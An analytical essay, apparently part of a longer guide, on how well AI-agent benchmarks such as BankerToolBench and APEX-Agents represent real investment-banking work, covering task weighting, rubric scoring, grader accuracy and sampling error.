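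$$w_i = \frac{\bar f_i - \min_j \bar f_j}{\max_j \bar f_j - \min_j \bar f_j} + \frac{\bar d_i - \min_j \bar d_j}{\max_j \bar d_j - \min_j \bar d_j}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ and $\bar d_i$ are the average frequency and duration ratings of workflow $i$.

They write that the resulting allocation reflects the relative importance of each task. But the bankers also rated the consequences of errors, and the weights as described do not include those ratings. Unless the designers intervened, a rare and short workflow would get almost no tasks under this rule, even if errors in it had serious consequences.

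The formula doesn't produce time shares either, because it adds frequency and duration instead of multiplying them. Consider a job with four invented tasks:

| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | True share of time | Scaled and added, actual values | Scaled and added, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 17% | 39% | 23% |
| B | 20 | 20 | 33% | 11% | 27% |
| C | 40 | 10 | 33% | 11% | 27% |
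| D | 2 | 100 | 17% | 39% | 23% |

A and D take 200 hours a year each, and B and C take 400 each. With actual values, A scores 1 for frequency and 0 for duration, while D scores the reverse. B scores only 0.09 for frequency, since (20 − 2)/(200 − 2) is 0.09, and 0.19 for duration. C scores 0.19 for frequency and 0.09 for duration. The totals for A, B, C and D are therefore 1, 0.28, 0.28 and 1. Tasks at the extreme of either scale receive far too much weight, and B and C, which take up most of the hours, receive too little.

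The last column is probably closer to what happened in BankerToolBench. Its duration scale goes from under 15 minutes to over a year in 11 steps, so each step roughly multiplies the time rather than adding a fixed number of hours. Ratings on such a scale are roughly logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values. The four tasks are now in the correct order, but the differences between them have shrunk. B takes twice as many hours as A but gets only 15 percent more weight. If the real ratings follow the same pattern, BankerToolBench has too few tasks from the workflows that take up most of bankers' time and too many from the minor ones.

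Even the correct order depends on the two scales covering similar ranges, because min-max scaling stretches whichever scale has the narrower range. In this example the ranges match, with the largest value 100 times the smallest on both scales. Min-max scaling also makes every share depend on the most extreme workflows. If the designer drops D, the logarithmic version gives A and B 33 percent each and C 35 percent, although B still takes twice as long as A and as long as C. Any workflow that comes last on both scales gets a share of zero.

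Adding limits the damage from bad ratings. If bankers thought D took 200 hours instead of 100, its calculated time share would rise from 17 to 29 percent, but its share in the logarithmic version would rise only from 23 to 24 percent. People are unreliable about durations, so a designer might reasonably accept a mix that is too even in exchange for one that is stable. That trade would be hard to justify for a claim about hours of work, because adding gives the wrong shares even when all the ratings are right.

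### The finished mix

Lau and colleagues report that they assigned categories to the task writers to keep the final mix close to the blueprint's target shares. They publish the final mix but not the target shares, so readers can't check how close it is. The mix could have drifted from the target because reviewers rejected many drafts. If they rejected bond tasks more often than merger tasks, for example, the benchmark would have too few bond tasks.

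Financial modelling accounts for 37 of the 100 tasks, valuation for 30 and client materials for 27. The most common specific workflows are valuations based on forecast cash flows (18 tasks), models of debt-funded takeovers and other credit models (15), comparisons with similar listed companies (10) and pitchbooks (8). Ten workflows have only one task each.

The survey covered five areas, including due diligence and a deal's process and timetable. The finished benchmark has two process and timetable tasks and no due diligence category, although it keeps one task on diligence calendars and one on legal management. Perhaps the value survey excluded this work, or the bankers rated it as rare and quick, or the writers couldn't turn it into good tasks. In the last case, the benchmark would underrepresent the job as the bankers described it. A table of each workflow's target and actual share would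 show which explanation is right.

### How much the mix changes the scores

The product groups, which are the bankers' specialisms, can be used to test the effect of the task mix. Lau and colleagues state that the proportions of tasks in each group mirror those of the organisations they surveyed, but they give no figures for the organisations. They do give the specialisms of the people who answered the job task analysis. Debt capital markets accounts for 16.6 percent of these respondents but only 6 percent of the tasks, and every model did worst in that group.

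| Product group | Share of tasks | Share of respondents | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 62% | 58.0% | 57.7 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| Leveraged finance | 19% | 15.5% | 61.3 | 51.2 | 57.9 |
| Equity capital markets | 10% | 10.9% | 64.2 | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| Debt capital markets | 6% | 16.6% | 41.7 | 39.8 | 32.0 |
| **Published total** | | | 58.1 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
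| **Total with respondents' shares** | | | 56.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

The other 3 percent of tasks combine mergers with leveraged finance, and the last row leaves them out. The respondents' shares add up to 101, so the calculation for GPT-5.4 is (58.0 × 57.7 + 15.5 × 61.3 + 10.9 × 64.2 + 16.6 × 41.7) ÷ 101 = 56.3.

GPT-5.4 loses nearly two points and stays in first place. Claude Opus 4.6 overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it is almost eight points better on the bond tasks. The switch doesn't require anything as high as 16.6 percent. If the other groups keep their current proportions, the two models are level when debt capital markets reaches about 10 percent of the benchmark, or four tasks more than it has now. (With only six bond tasks, the scores for that group are themselves very uncertain.)

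The respondents' shares are not the correct weights. The number of respondents in each specialism depends partly on whom the researchers recruited, and bankers could choose more than one specialism. Even an accurate headcount would not show how many hours each group spends on work that produces a file, since bond bankers may spend more of their day on the phone to investors. The calculation shows only that a plausible alternative mix changes which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

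GPT-5.4's overall lead is much more secure. Claude Opus 4.6 beats it on client materials, 60.3 to 58.8, but is so far behind on everything else that client materials would have to make up about 83 percent of the benchmark for Claude to take the lead. A bank that wants an agent only for slide decks might still prefer Claude.

Lau and colleagues tested whether their ranking of nine models depends on the weights of the rubric items, but they report no such test for the task mix. They replaced the original weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with equal weights, a milder scale (1, 2, 4, 6) and a steeper one (1, 9, 25, 100). They also tripled the weight of each of the six categories of rubric item in turn. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models switch order. It never fell below 0.944, which means that at most one of the 36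 pairs switched. When they tripled category weights, the only change was that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched places.

Reweighting by respondents' shares swaps the same two models and leaves the rest of the nine-model ranking unchanged. So the ranking seems about as robust to this change of mix as to changes in the rubric weights. The scores are less robust, which matters to anyone who reads 58.1 as a measure of competence rather than using it only to rank models.

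APEX-Agents uses a simpler task mix, with 160 tasks each for investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Vidgen and colleagues used their survey of working time only to inform the task writers. Equal numbers are sensible for comparing the three jobs, because each job's score is based on the same number of tasks. But the overall score then represents a hypothetical worker who splits their tasks equally among the three professions.

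In the original results, Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 overall, 24.0 percent of tasks to 23.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its lead came entirely from law, where it scored 25.9 against 18.9. On banking and consulting alone, GPT-5.2 would have led, 25.0 to 23.0. A firm without lawyers should therefore average the results for the jobs it has instead of using the overall score. Benchmark designers can make this easy by publishing scores for each kind of task, so users can apply their own weights.

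### Estimating time shares from O\*NET

Designers who can't afford a survey of their own can start from O\*NET's frequency ratings, but they have to supply the durations themselves.

Bouquet and Sheffi treat all tasks in an occupation as taking the same amount of time, so they only need to turn the ratings into yearly counts. O\*NET first asks workers whether a task is part of their job and then how often they do it, in seven categories. Bouquet and Sheffi convert these categories into 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 times a year, where 260 means once every working day and 2,080 means once every working hour. People who never do the task count as 0. If half the workers do a task daily and the rest never do, the average is 130 times a year. A task's share is its average divided by the sum of the averages for all tasks in the occupation.

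For the four tasks in the example above, this method would give shares of 76 percent for A, 8 percent for B, 15 percent for C and 1 percent for D, compared with true shares of 17, 33, 33 and 17 percent. Bouquet and Sheffi recognise that their shares may underweight long, infrequent work. To see how much this matters, they recalculated the shares assuming that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86 percent of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks were assumed to take twice as long, and 56 percent when they were assumed to take five times as long.

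They argue that frequency dominates because it varies by a factor of up to 2,080, while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. This may hold for many occupations, but it is a poor assumption for junior bankers, who may update a table in minutes and spend days on a model. The test also gives every non-routine task in an occupation the same extra time, so it can't show what happens when the rarest tasks are also the longest, which is when ignoring duration would cause the largest error.

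Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate the durations instead. They first tried asking a language model how long each task takes, but the answers implied more working hours than people actually work. So they asked GPT-5.2 an easier question: which of two tasks takes longer to do once? They discarded answers in which the model was unsure, and combined the rest into a ranking for each occupation. They then calculated durations that satisfy two conditions:

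$$\sum_t w_t f_t = 7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_a \geq w_b + \epsilon \ \text{ whenever } a \text{ ranks just above } b$$

Here $f_t$ is how many times a day workers do task $t$, $w_t$ is how many hours it takes each time, and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum gap. The first condition makes the tasks fill a seven-hour day, which leaves an hour for breaks and work that O\*NET doesn't list. Many sets of durations can satisfy both conditions, so the method picks the set with the largest gap between the longest and the shortest task.

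Instead of assuming equal durations, this method assumes that O\*NET's frequencies and task lists are right, that people do one task at a time, that the model can rank tasks by length, and that durations in a job vary widely. The researchers checked the ranking with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers. Kendall's τ between the method's ranking and the workers' combined ranking was between 0.50 and 0.66, about as close as a typical worker's ranking came to the combined one. Nobody checked the hours. In 64 percent of occupations, the two conditions couldn't both hold, so the researchers had to drop part of the ranking, starting with the shortest tasks.

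Frequency alone is a poor guide to how much time tasks take. Ranking tasks by O\*NET frequency had a statistically significant correlation with ranking them by estimated time in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the average correlation was negative (−0.32), so the more frequent tasks tended to take up less time. Frequency multiplied by importance did much better, with a significant correlation in 575 occupations.

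This is a strong reason not to use frequency alone, but it isn't decisive. The time estimates depend on a language model's rankings and on a rule that favours large differences in duration, which tends to give long, rare tasks more hours. The researchers also tried a rule that favours equal time shares, and their main conclusions about AI and jobs hardly changed, but that doesn't confirm any particular task's share. Settling the question would require recording how workers in several occupations actually spend their time.

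Until then, O\*NET estimates are most useful for finding gross errors in a draft blueprint. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that the tasks on which language models could save a lot of time make up 37 percent of an actuary's task list but 89 percent of the working day. A benchmark with the same number of problems for each listed task would mostly test the remaining work, such as negotiating contract terms and testifying before public agencies. That mix would be badly wrong even if the 89 percent estimate were too high by a third.

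## Writing and grading tasks so that they stay true to the job

A blueprint may allot six tasks to merger models without describing any of them. Someone who has built such models then has to write the requests, supply what an agent needs to carry them out, and decide how to grade the results. Choices made at this stage can make a benchmark less like the real job, even if its blueprint is excellent.

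### From a blueprint cell to a task

For BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues recruited task writers with at least two years of experience in investment banking, who had to pass an assessment and complete training on rubrics. Each writer received a category of work, recalled a typical request in that category, collected the files a junior banker would have, did the work, and wrote a rubric. At least four experienced bankers from several institutions reviewed each task and had to agree on the rubric items and their weights. Reviewers from a single bank might have mistaken its habits for industry standards.

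In one published task, a senior banker who wants to pitch a merger between two defence companies, Raytheon and General Dynamics, asks a junior for a spreadsheet showing whether Raytheon's earnings per share would rise. The request gives the price, the mix of shares and cash, and the expected savings. It also specifies the number of decimal places, the order of the sections and the row for the header. Few senior bankers would write all that, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their requests contain slightly more instructions than real ones. The extra detail makes grading fairer, because an agent can't lose marks for not guessing a preference, but it also removes decisions that a junior banker would normally make.

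Writers who do the task themselves confirm that it is possible and produce reference values for the rubric. But they know what they meant, so they can easily overlook a gap in the request. When Vidgen and colleagues timed other experts on 96 APEX-Agents tasks, they found a minor problem with the request, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10 percent of the tasks, despite several earlier rounds of review.

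### Turning rubric items into a score

Each BankerToolBench rubric item is a pass-or-fail check with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). A task has 150 items on average. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $p_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score for the task is

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here is a small rubric for the merger model. The first three items and their results come from a real attempt by GPT-5.4, and the last two are invented.

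| Rubric item | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The balance sheet balances | 10 | Fail |
| Total funding is within 5% of \$122.6 billion | 10 | Pass |
| Calculated values are formulas, not typed-in numbers | 10 | Fail |
| The sensitivity table has five rows and five columns | 5 | Pass |
| The header is in row 2 | 1 | Pass |

The agent passes three of the five items but earns 16 of 36 points, a score of 44 out of 100. It scored 54 on the full 167-item rubric.

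In a long rubric, even a critical item has little effect on the score. If 150 items have an average weight of 5, failing one critical item deducts 10 of 750 points, so a spreadsheet whose balance sheet doesn't balance could still score 98.7 out of 100. Lau and colleagues say that files scoring above 95 can be unfit for a client. They had bankers check that failing any critical item would make the work unacceptable. GPT-5.4 passed every critical item on 2 percent of tasks, and no other model did better than 1 percent.

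The weighted percentage is useful for comparing models because it gives credit for partial progress. A bank that wants to know whether an agent can do the work learns more from the share of tasks without a critical failure, provided that the grading is accurate.

### Choosing tasks because agents fail them

Task writers for APEX-Agents could test their drafts on agents running GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then revise the tasks, which Vidgen and colleagues describe as a way to "adversarially iterate". This is useful because a benchmark can't separate agents or measure the next generation if every agent solves nearly every task. But tasks that writers have revised until agents fail are no longer a fair sample of ordinary work.

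Suppose an agent can complete 80 of 100 ordinary requests. If a designer keeps the 20 it failed and 20 of the 80 it completed, the agent's score falls from 80 to 50 percent, although neither the agent nor the job has changed.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes a more explicit selection for difficulty. Frontier models scored consistently high on a pool of 599 candidate tasks, so the designers ranked the simulated workplaces by how badly three models did on the hardest tasks in each, and built the benchmark from the ten hardest workplaces. As with GDPx, an agent could therefore score low and still do ordinary work well. The designers had already removed 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse or ask for missing information, because there were few of them and someone would have had to answer the agent's questions. As a result, the benchmark can't show whether an agent notices that a client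 forgot to send half the invoices, and catching such gaps is a routine part of accounting.

Selecting tasks for difficulty can also distort comparisons between models, because writers who revise a task until a certain model fails will tend to find that model's particular weaknesses. The three models that the APEX-Agents writers could test against all scored between 18.3 and 18.4 percent. The two leaders, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not among those three and scored about five points higher, though Gemini 3 Flash is a cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 3 Pro. Selection could explain part of this gap. The evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5, and Grok 4, which was not among the three either, scored only 15.2 percent.

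Agents also fail tasks that are broken, for instance because the instructions omit something the grading requires. Suppose 5 of 100 draft tasks are broken and impossible to pass, and agents fail a tenth of the other 95. A designer who keeps only the tasks that agents fail will have 5 broken tasks and about 10 sound ones, so about a third of the benchmark will be broken.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports something similar for real benchmarks. The researchers began with 6,627 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of their attempts. Among the hardest candidates, reviewers rejected roughly one in three as broken. After further selection and repairs, 82 tasks remained. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of how people produced a benchmark of command-line tasks, warns that designers can end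 up rewarding poor specifications if they don't find out why every agent fails a task before accepting it.

The best solution is probably to keep two sets of tasks. One follows the blueprint with no filter for difficulty, and supports the claim about the job. The other contains hard tasks for telling the best agents apart, and its scores are reported separately.

### Asking for less than the job requires

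Of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, 422 require only a message as output. In one, the agent must reply with a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from the annual accounts. Vidgen and colleagues point out that an agent can reach such a number only by getting many intermediate steps right. This is a fair defence of the format, and a single number is much easier to grade than a spreadsheet.

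But a senior banker usually wants the spreadsheet as well, because the client will ask what happens at a different price. GPT-5.4's merger model, for example, puts the combined company's earnings at \$5.66 per share, while the reference model, built by a banker, puts them at \$5.56. A grader that checked only this number and allowed a 5 percent error would have passed the work. But the balance sheet was off by \$1.8 billion because the agent had omitted the stakes that outside shareholders hold in Raytheon's subsidiaries. The agent had also typed Raytheon's net income into a cell that needed a formula.

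In APEX-Agents, the three best agents scored between 4.9 and 7.2 percent lower on the 58 tasks that require the agent to produce a file. These tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of producing a file. Because 88 percent of the benchmark's tasks end in a message, it provides little evidence about work that ends in a file.

### Work that the tests don't check

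A task can require the full product while the grading covers only part of it. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that designers publish a four-field record, which makes such omissions easier to find. Their main example comes from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. The last column applies the same record to the merger model.

| Field | What it records | APEX-SWE upload task | Merger model |
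|---|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The work that the task stands for | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records | Analysis |
| Tested setting | Materials, tools, role and starting point | A local data file and a simulated cloud service; the task ends before deployment | A written request, supplied files and market data; no colleagues |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and an uploaded file whose rows match the original | A spreadsheet that a senior banker can check and change |
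| Evaluated result | What the grading checks | The script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place | 167 rubric items |

In the upload task, an agent has to write a script that copies a list of users, users.csv, to cloud storage. The script is graded with six tests, none of which compares the uploaded rows with the original. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts to try out the tests. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. The researchers then added a single check that compared the rows. The three faulty scripts failed it, and the correct script passed.

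They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks in which agents connect different business systems. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the output that the source data determined. In 10 they checked part of it, and in 3 they checked none. An output with altered data could therefore pass every test in 13 tasks. In one of those 13, a script that never contacted the ticketing system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests.

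The researchers ran faulty scripts for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the rest from the code. Two of the researchers coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25, so the exact count is slightly uncertain. The audit shows that a pass in these tasks is poor evidence that the data are right, but it doesn't show that any agent on the leaderboard altered data. Most of the gaps were in tasks with many records, probably because checking a whole table takes more work than checking one ticket.

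Designers can't test everything, so Hua and colleagues distinguish evaluation gaps from scope boundaries. An evaluation gap is a requirement that appears in the task materials or the benchmark's own claim but isn't checked in grading. The designer should either add a check or narrow the claim. A scope boundary is a requirement that comes only from the wider workflow. For example, a GDPval task asks for a tool to assess the risk of giving grants to different applicants. The request says the tool must work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric doesn't check this, which is an evaluation gap. In a real agency, somebody would also have to approve and archive the tool. GDPval doesn't claim to cover those steps, so leaving them out doesn't make its scores invalid for its own claim, but the scores don't support a claim about managing grants.

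### Demands that are not part of the job

Tasks also become less true to the job when agents lose marks for things that a competent employee would know from context or be free to decide. In BankerToolBench, one agent failed a rubric item because its slides used Netflix red as an accent colour instead of the bank's standard blue. A new analyst would get the right colour automatically by opening the bank's template.

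A valuation of Uber in BankerToolBench raises a more serious problem. The request specifies the discount rate and the method for estimating the company's final value, but not the revenue growth rate. The banker's reference model assumes 7 percent a year. Claude Opus 4.6 began with about 12.5 percent and more than doubled the profit forecast for the final year. One critical grading item requires a company value within 5 percent of \$84.5 billion, and Claude's answer was \$174.7 billion. Claude's model had other faults, including that it contained no formulas. But Uber's revenue had grown by 18 percent the year before, so 12.5 percent is not obviously a worse assumption than 7. Unless the supplied files showed which rate to use, this item partly tests whether the agent made the same guess as the task's writer.

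Lau and colleagues tested how much missing context matters by asking the task writers to add two layers of guidance to the requests. The first was banking knowledge, such as definitions and conventions, and the second was formatting instructions, such as the expected layout and labels. Both layers improved scores significantly. Lau and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of the field and could improve with more training on banking data.

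That is plausible for the first layer. The second has another possible explanation. People who knew the rubric wrote the guidance, so its description of the expected layout may have revealed what the grader would look for. A useful control would be to give the original requests to bankers who hadn't worked on them. If they lost marks for the same layout items, the rubric would be testing unstated preferences. Even with both layers, agents made errors in financial logic, broke formulas and gave inconsistent figures in different files, so missing context can't explain all the failures.

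The agent software made much less difference. Lau and colleagues ran two models in three open-source harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 56.7 |

The largest gap is 2.2 points, and repeated runs of the same combination had a standard deviation of up to 1.5, so the scores seem to depend mainly on the model, at least among general-purpose harnesses. Lau and colleagues didn't test the model developers' own harnesses or any designed for finance. Running costs varied more than scores. With GPT-5.2, OpenHands cost \$2.32 per task and OpenCode \$1.10.

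All three harnesses ran in the same environment, so comparing them can't reveal a handicap they share. In OpenCode, the harness used for the main results, agents edit spreadsheets by writing Python scripts, while bankers use Excel. Faulty code or formulas were the largest category of failure for every model, from 41 percent of GPT-5.4's failures to 72 percent of Qwen 3.5's. Some of these are banking errors, such as a wrong formula, but others are programming errors that no banker would have a reason to make. If the claim is about financial skill alone, the programming errors are construct-irrelevant variance.

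### How accurate are automated graders?

A single run of BankerToolBench requires about 15,000 pass-or-fail decisions (100 tasks with 150 items each), so Lau and colleagues automated the grading. Their grader is also an agent, which opens the files, runs code, looks up market data and consults a document on banking conventions. A simpler grader that first converts a spreadsheet to text could lose the formulas and be unable to check them.

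To test the grader, two bankers independently marked 1,356 items from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The grader agreed with this consensus on 88.2 percent of items, while the two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6 percent. Lau and colleagues describe the grader as comparable to a trained human, which is reasonable, but these two figures exaggerate its performance. Two people who each make a few mistakes will agree with each other less often than either agrees with the right answer. Against the consensus, the bankers scored 90.9 and 85.8 percent, so the grader falls between them. (Their own marks helped to form the consensus, which gives them some advantage.)

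The errors are also lopsided. The grader correctly passed 93.3 percent of the items that deserved to pass, but it wrongly passed 18.6 percent of those that should have failed:

| Category of rubric item | Items marked | Failed items wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 354 | 13.2% |
| Client readiness and presentation | 466 | 14.4% |
| Transparency | 161 | 20.3% |
| Internal consistency | 135 | 22.7% |
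| Instruction following | 229 | 39.6% |

The last figure is a serious weakness in a benchmark about carrying out a manager's requests. The published rates imply that only about 69 of the 229 instruction-following items should have failed. With so few, the true rate of wrong passes could easily be 30 or 50 percent, and even 30 percent is far too high.

Let $p$ be the true pass rate, $q$ the reported one, $r$ the share of good items that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of bad items that it passes. Then

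$$q = rp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Correcting GPT-5.4's score of 58.1 this way gives (58.1 − 18.6) ÷ (93.3 − 18.6), or about 53. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29.4 would fall to about 14. Lenient grading helps weak agents more because they have more failures for the grader to miss. These corrections are rough, since they ignore the weights and apply error rates from 13 tasks to all 100. The outputs in that sample also averaged 65, higher than any model's overall score, and the grader may make different errors on worse files.

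Wrong fails can sharply lower scores on the stricter measure. If a task has 20 critical items and the grader independently rejects 6.7 percent of correct answers, a perfect file will pass all 20 only a quarter of the time (0.933²⁰). GPT-5.4's 2 percent is therefore partly a result of wrong fails, though wrong passes raise it. A designer who wants to report this measure should have people check the critical items.

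APEX-Agents has a much more accurate grader. It matched experts on 98.5 percent of 747 decisions and wrongly passed only 1.3 percent of failures. Both benchmarks use a version of Gemini 3 Flash for grading, so most of the difference probably comes from what the grader has to check. Deciding whether a message contains the right ratio is much easier than deciding whether a spreadsheet's assumptions flow through correctly. Designers who make tasks more faithful to the job should expect less accurate grading and plan for more human checks.

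### Correct rankings with wrong scores

Lau and colleagues also tested how grading errors might affect their ranking. In 500 simulations, they changed individual grading decisions at random, using the error rates for each category. GPT-5.4 stayed first and GPT-5.2 second every time, and only the third to fifth places changed. The simulation treats errors as independent, so it wouldn't show the effect of a grader that favours one model's style. Still, it is good evidence that the top of the ranking can stay the same even when the grader makes many mistakes, although the scores themselves can be several points too high.

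Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show how far order and level can come apart. They use the example of a paralegal who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits. An automated grader gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the paralegal would accept three of the five summaries and the grader would accept none. In general, replacing each score $x$ with

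$$x' = ax + b, \qquad a > 0$$

leaves the order unchanged, while a suitable choice of $b$ can move the average anywhere. So even perfect agreement about order is no evidence about the share of acceptable work.

Lyu and Thompson tested 33 grader configurations from six model families against 4,501 ratings by workers with experience in the relevant occupations. The workers found 61.1 percent of the AI responses acceptable. The graders found between 3.0 and 97.9 percent of the same responses acceptable, though every grader ordered pairs of responses better than chance. Claude Opus 4.7, the harshest grader, scored responses 3.2 points below the workers on average. Most responses were acceptable in 0.3 percent of occupations according to its ratings, compared with 68.7 percent according to the workers' ratings.

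Matching the workers' average score isn't enough either. The grader based on GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, but it accepted 78.4 percent of responses because its scores clustered around the cutoff.

The workers' 61.1 percent may not be the true figure, because each response had only one rating, the workers reported their own experience, and some workers may have been too generous. But the graders can't all be right when their answers differ by 95 percentage points. The results apply less directly to BankerToolBench, because these graders gave overall ratings instead of checking specific rubric items, which leaves more room for them to differ on what "acceptable" means.

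Designers often choose a grader by how well it reproduces human rankings. This suits a claim that one agent is better than another, but a claim of competence requires an accurate estimate of how often the work is good enough, because a bank has to know this. When Lyu and Thompson chose graders by how well they matched human rankings, the estimated share of acceptable responses was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Choosing the grader whose acceptance rate was closest to the workers' reduced the average error to 5.8 points.

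Designers can also use human ratings to correct the scores. Correcting the average rating still left a typical error of 10.7 points in the share of acceptable responses. Correcting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less. But a constant guess based on the workers' acceptance rate did about as well without any grader, and the corrected scores explained at most 8.5 percent of the variation in individual ratings. Such a correction can therefore give the right overall rate for a familiar mix of agents and still be wrong about a new one. Before publishing an acceptance rate for a new agent, a designer should have professionals grade a random sample of that agent's work.

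## From the sampled tasks to the rest of the job

Even perfect grading would show only how well each agent did the 100 tasks in BankerToolBench, and a bank's next request won't be one of them. Inferring performance on other tasks of the same kinds, which Kane calls generalization, is a sampling problem. The US military worked on this problem for human workers long before anyone tested AI agents.

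### How the military chose tasks

In the 1980s the armed services built hands-on tests in which service members did parts of their real jobs while examiners watched. A military job could contain up to 800 tasks, but a test of six to eight hours had room for only 15 to 30. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), from a National Research Council committee that advised the project, sets two conditions for treating so few tasks as representative of a whole job. Testers must select the tasks systematically from a list based on a job analysis, and the test versions must preserve the important features of the tasks and of the behaviour they require.

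Most testers let experts choose the tasks, a method called purposive selection. With so few tasks, a random draw could easily miss something essential. Congress was also watching the project, and a test that didn't look like the job would have been hard to defend.

Supporters of random selection replied that testers can calculate a margin of error for the whole job only if every task has a known chance of selection. They also doubted the experts' judgment, since Army and Navy panels had disagreed substantially about which tasks were critical. The committee preferred stratified random sampling, in which experts divide the job's tasks into groups and testers draw at random from each group, partly because it wanted scores to show how competent a person was, not only how people ranked. Benchmark designers who claim that a model is competent have the same reason to sample this way. The Marine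 Corps adopted random sampling, but purposive selection remained far more common.

The committee also checked an expert selection by comparing the 22 tasks that experts had chosen for a test of Navy radio operators with the full list of 124. On average, 36 percent of radio operators had performed a given task on the list, compared with 60 percent for a task on the test. Random samples of 22 tasks would vary with a standard error of about 4.6 points (21.5/√22), so the experts' selection was about five standard errors above the list's average. Its average importance was only one standard error above the list's, which could easily be chance.

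The committee concluded that the test overrepresented common tasks. This is true if every task on the list counts equally, but a test meant to represent working hours should favour common tasks, because a radio operator spends more of the day on them than on rare ones. Designers need to decide in the blueprint what a sample should represent before they can check whether it is representative.

The committee also proposed a compromise. A computer draws many random samples and discards those with an unrepresentative average importance, frequency or difficulty. Experts then veto up to, say, 10 percent of the remaining samples, and the computer picks one of the rest at random. A benchmark designer with access to a bank's records could do something similar with past requests. The bankers who wrote tasks for BankerToolBench instead recalled typical requests in the categories they were given, so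 the selection within each category was purposive. The margins of error below treat the tasks as random draws and don't account for any bias in which requests the bankers found easy to remember.

### How precise is the score?

The score for the whole job is again the sum of each group's share times its average score, which statisticians call a stratified estimate. If group $h$ makes up a share $p_h$ of the job, and the benchmark contains $n_h$ tasks from it with a standard deviation of $s_h$ in their scores, the standard error of this estimate is

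$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{p_h^2 s_h^2}{n_h}}$$

If we assume that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in every group, and the number of tasks in each group matches its share, 100 tasks give a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 points, and a 95 percent margin of about ±4 points. For a group of six tasks, such as BankerToolBench's merger models or its bond tasks, the standard error is 20/√6, or about 8 points, and the margin is about ±16 points.

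Even that margin is too narrow for such a small group. If the designer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same six tasks, the margin grows to about 21 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Lau and colleagues write that agents particularly struggle with merger models. The nine AI models averaged 35.2 on these six tasks and 57.5 on the five tasks about identifying buyers or targets. With a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, the standard error of that 22-point gap is about 12. The gap could therefore be chance, especially as these are two of the most extreme results among eleven groups. Averages over nine models may vary less than 20 points between tasks, which would make the finding somewhat stronger. But five or six tasks are too few for a bank to decide which work to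 delegate. To get a standard error of 4 in each of ten workflows, a designer would need 25 tasks per workflow, or 250 in total. For pass-or-fail tasks, *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can calculate how many are needed to detect a given difference between two models.

Under the same formula, changing the product groups' weights afterwards to the survey respondents' shares raises the standard error only slightly, from about 2.0 to 2.2, but the six bond tasks then account for more than a third of the variance.

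Comparisons between agents are more precise than the scores themselves, because both agents do the same tasks and an unusually hard task lowers both scores. Lau and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on 70 percent of the tasks. If the two models were equally good, the figure would be 50 percent, give or take 10, so GPT-5.4 is probably better, even though their overall scores of 58.1 and 56.1 each have a margin of error of about 4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 54 percent of the tasks, so those two could be equally good. A benchmark can therefore have enough tasks to rank two agents but too few to measure precisely how competent either one is.

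The military project also showed how much the choice of tasks matters. Two examiners watched 26 Navy machinist's mates do 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, and the examiners' total scores correlated at 0.99. The average correlation between performance on one task and performance on another was only 0.19, according to the National Research Council. Different sailors were good at different tasks. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the 11-task test had a reliability of 0.72, and reaching 0.90 would have taken 39 tasks. Adding examiners would have made almost no difference to the reliability. BankerToolBench's grader is much less accurate than those examiners, so its designers have reason to improve the grading as well as add tasks.

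### Why repeated runs don't measure sampling error

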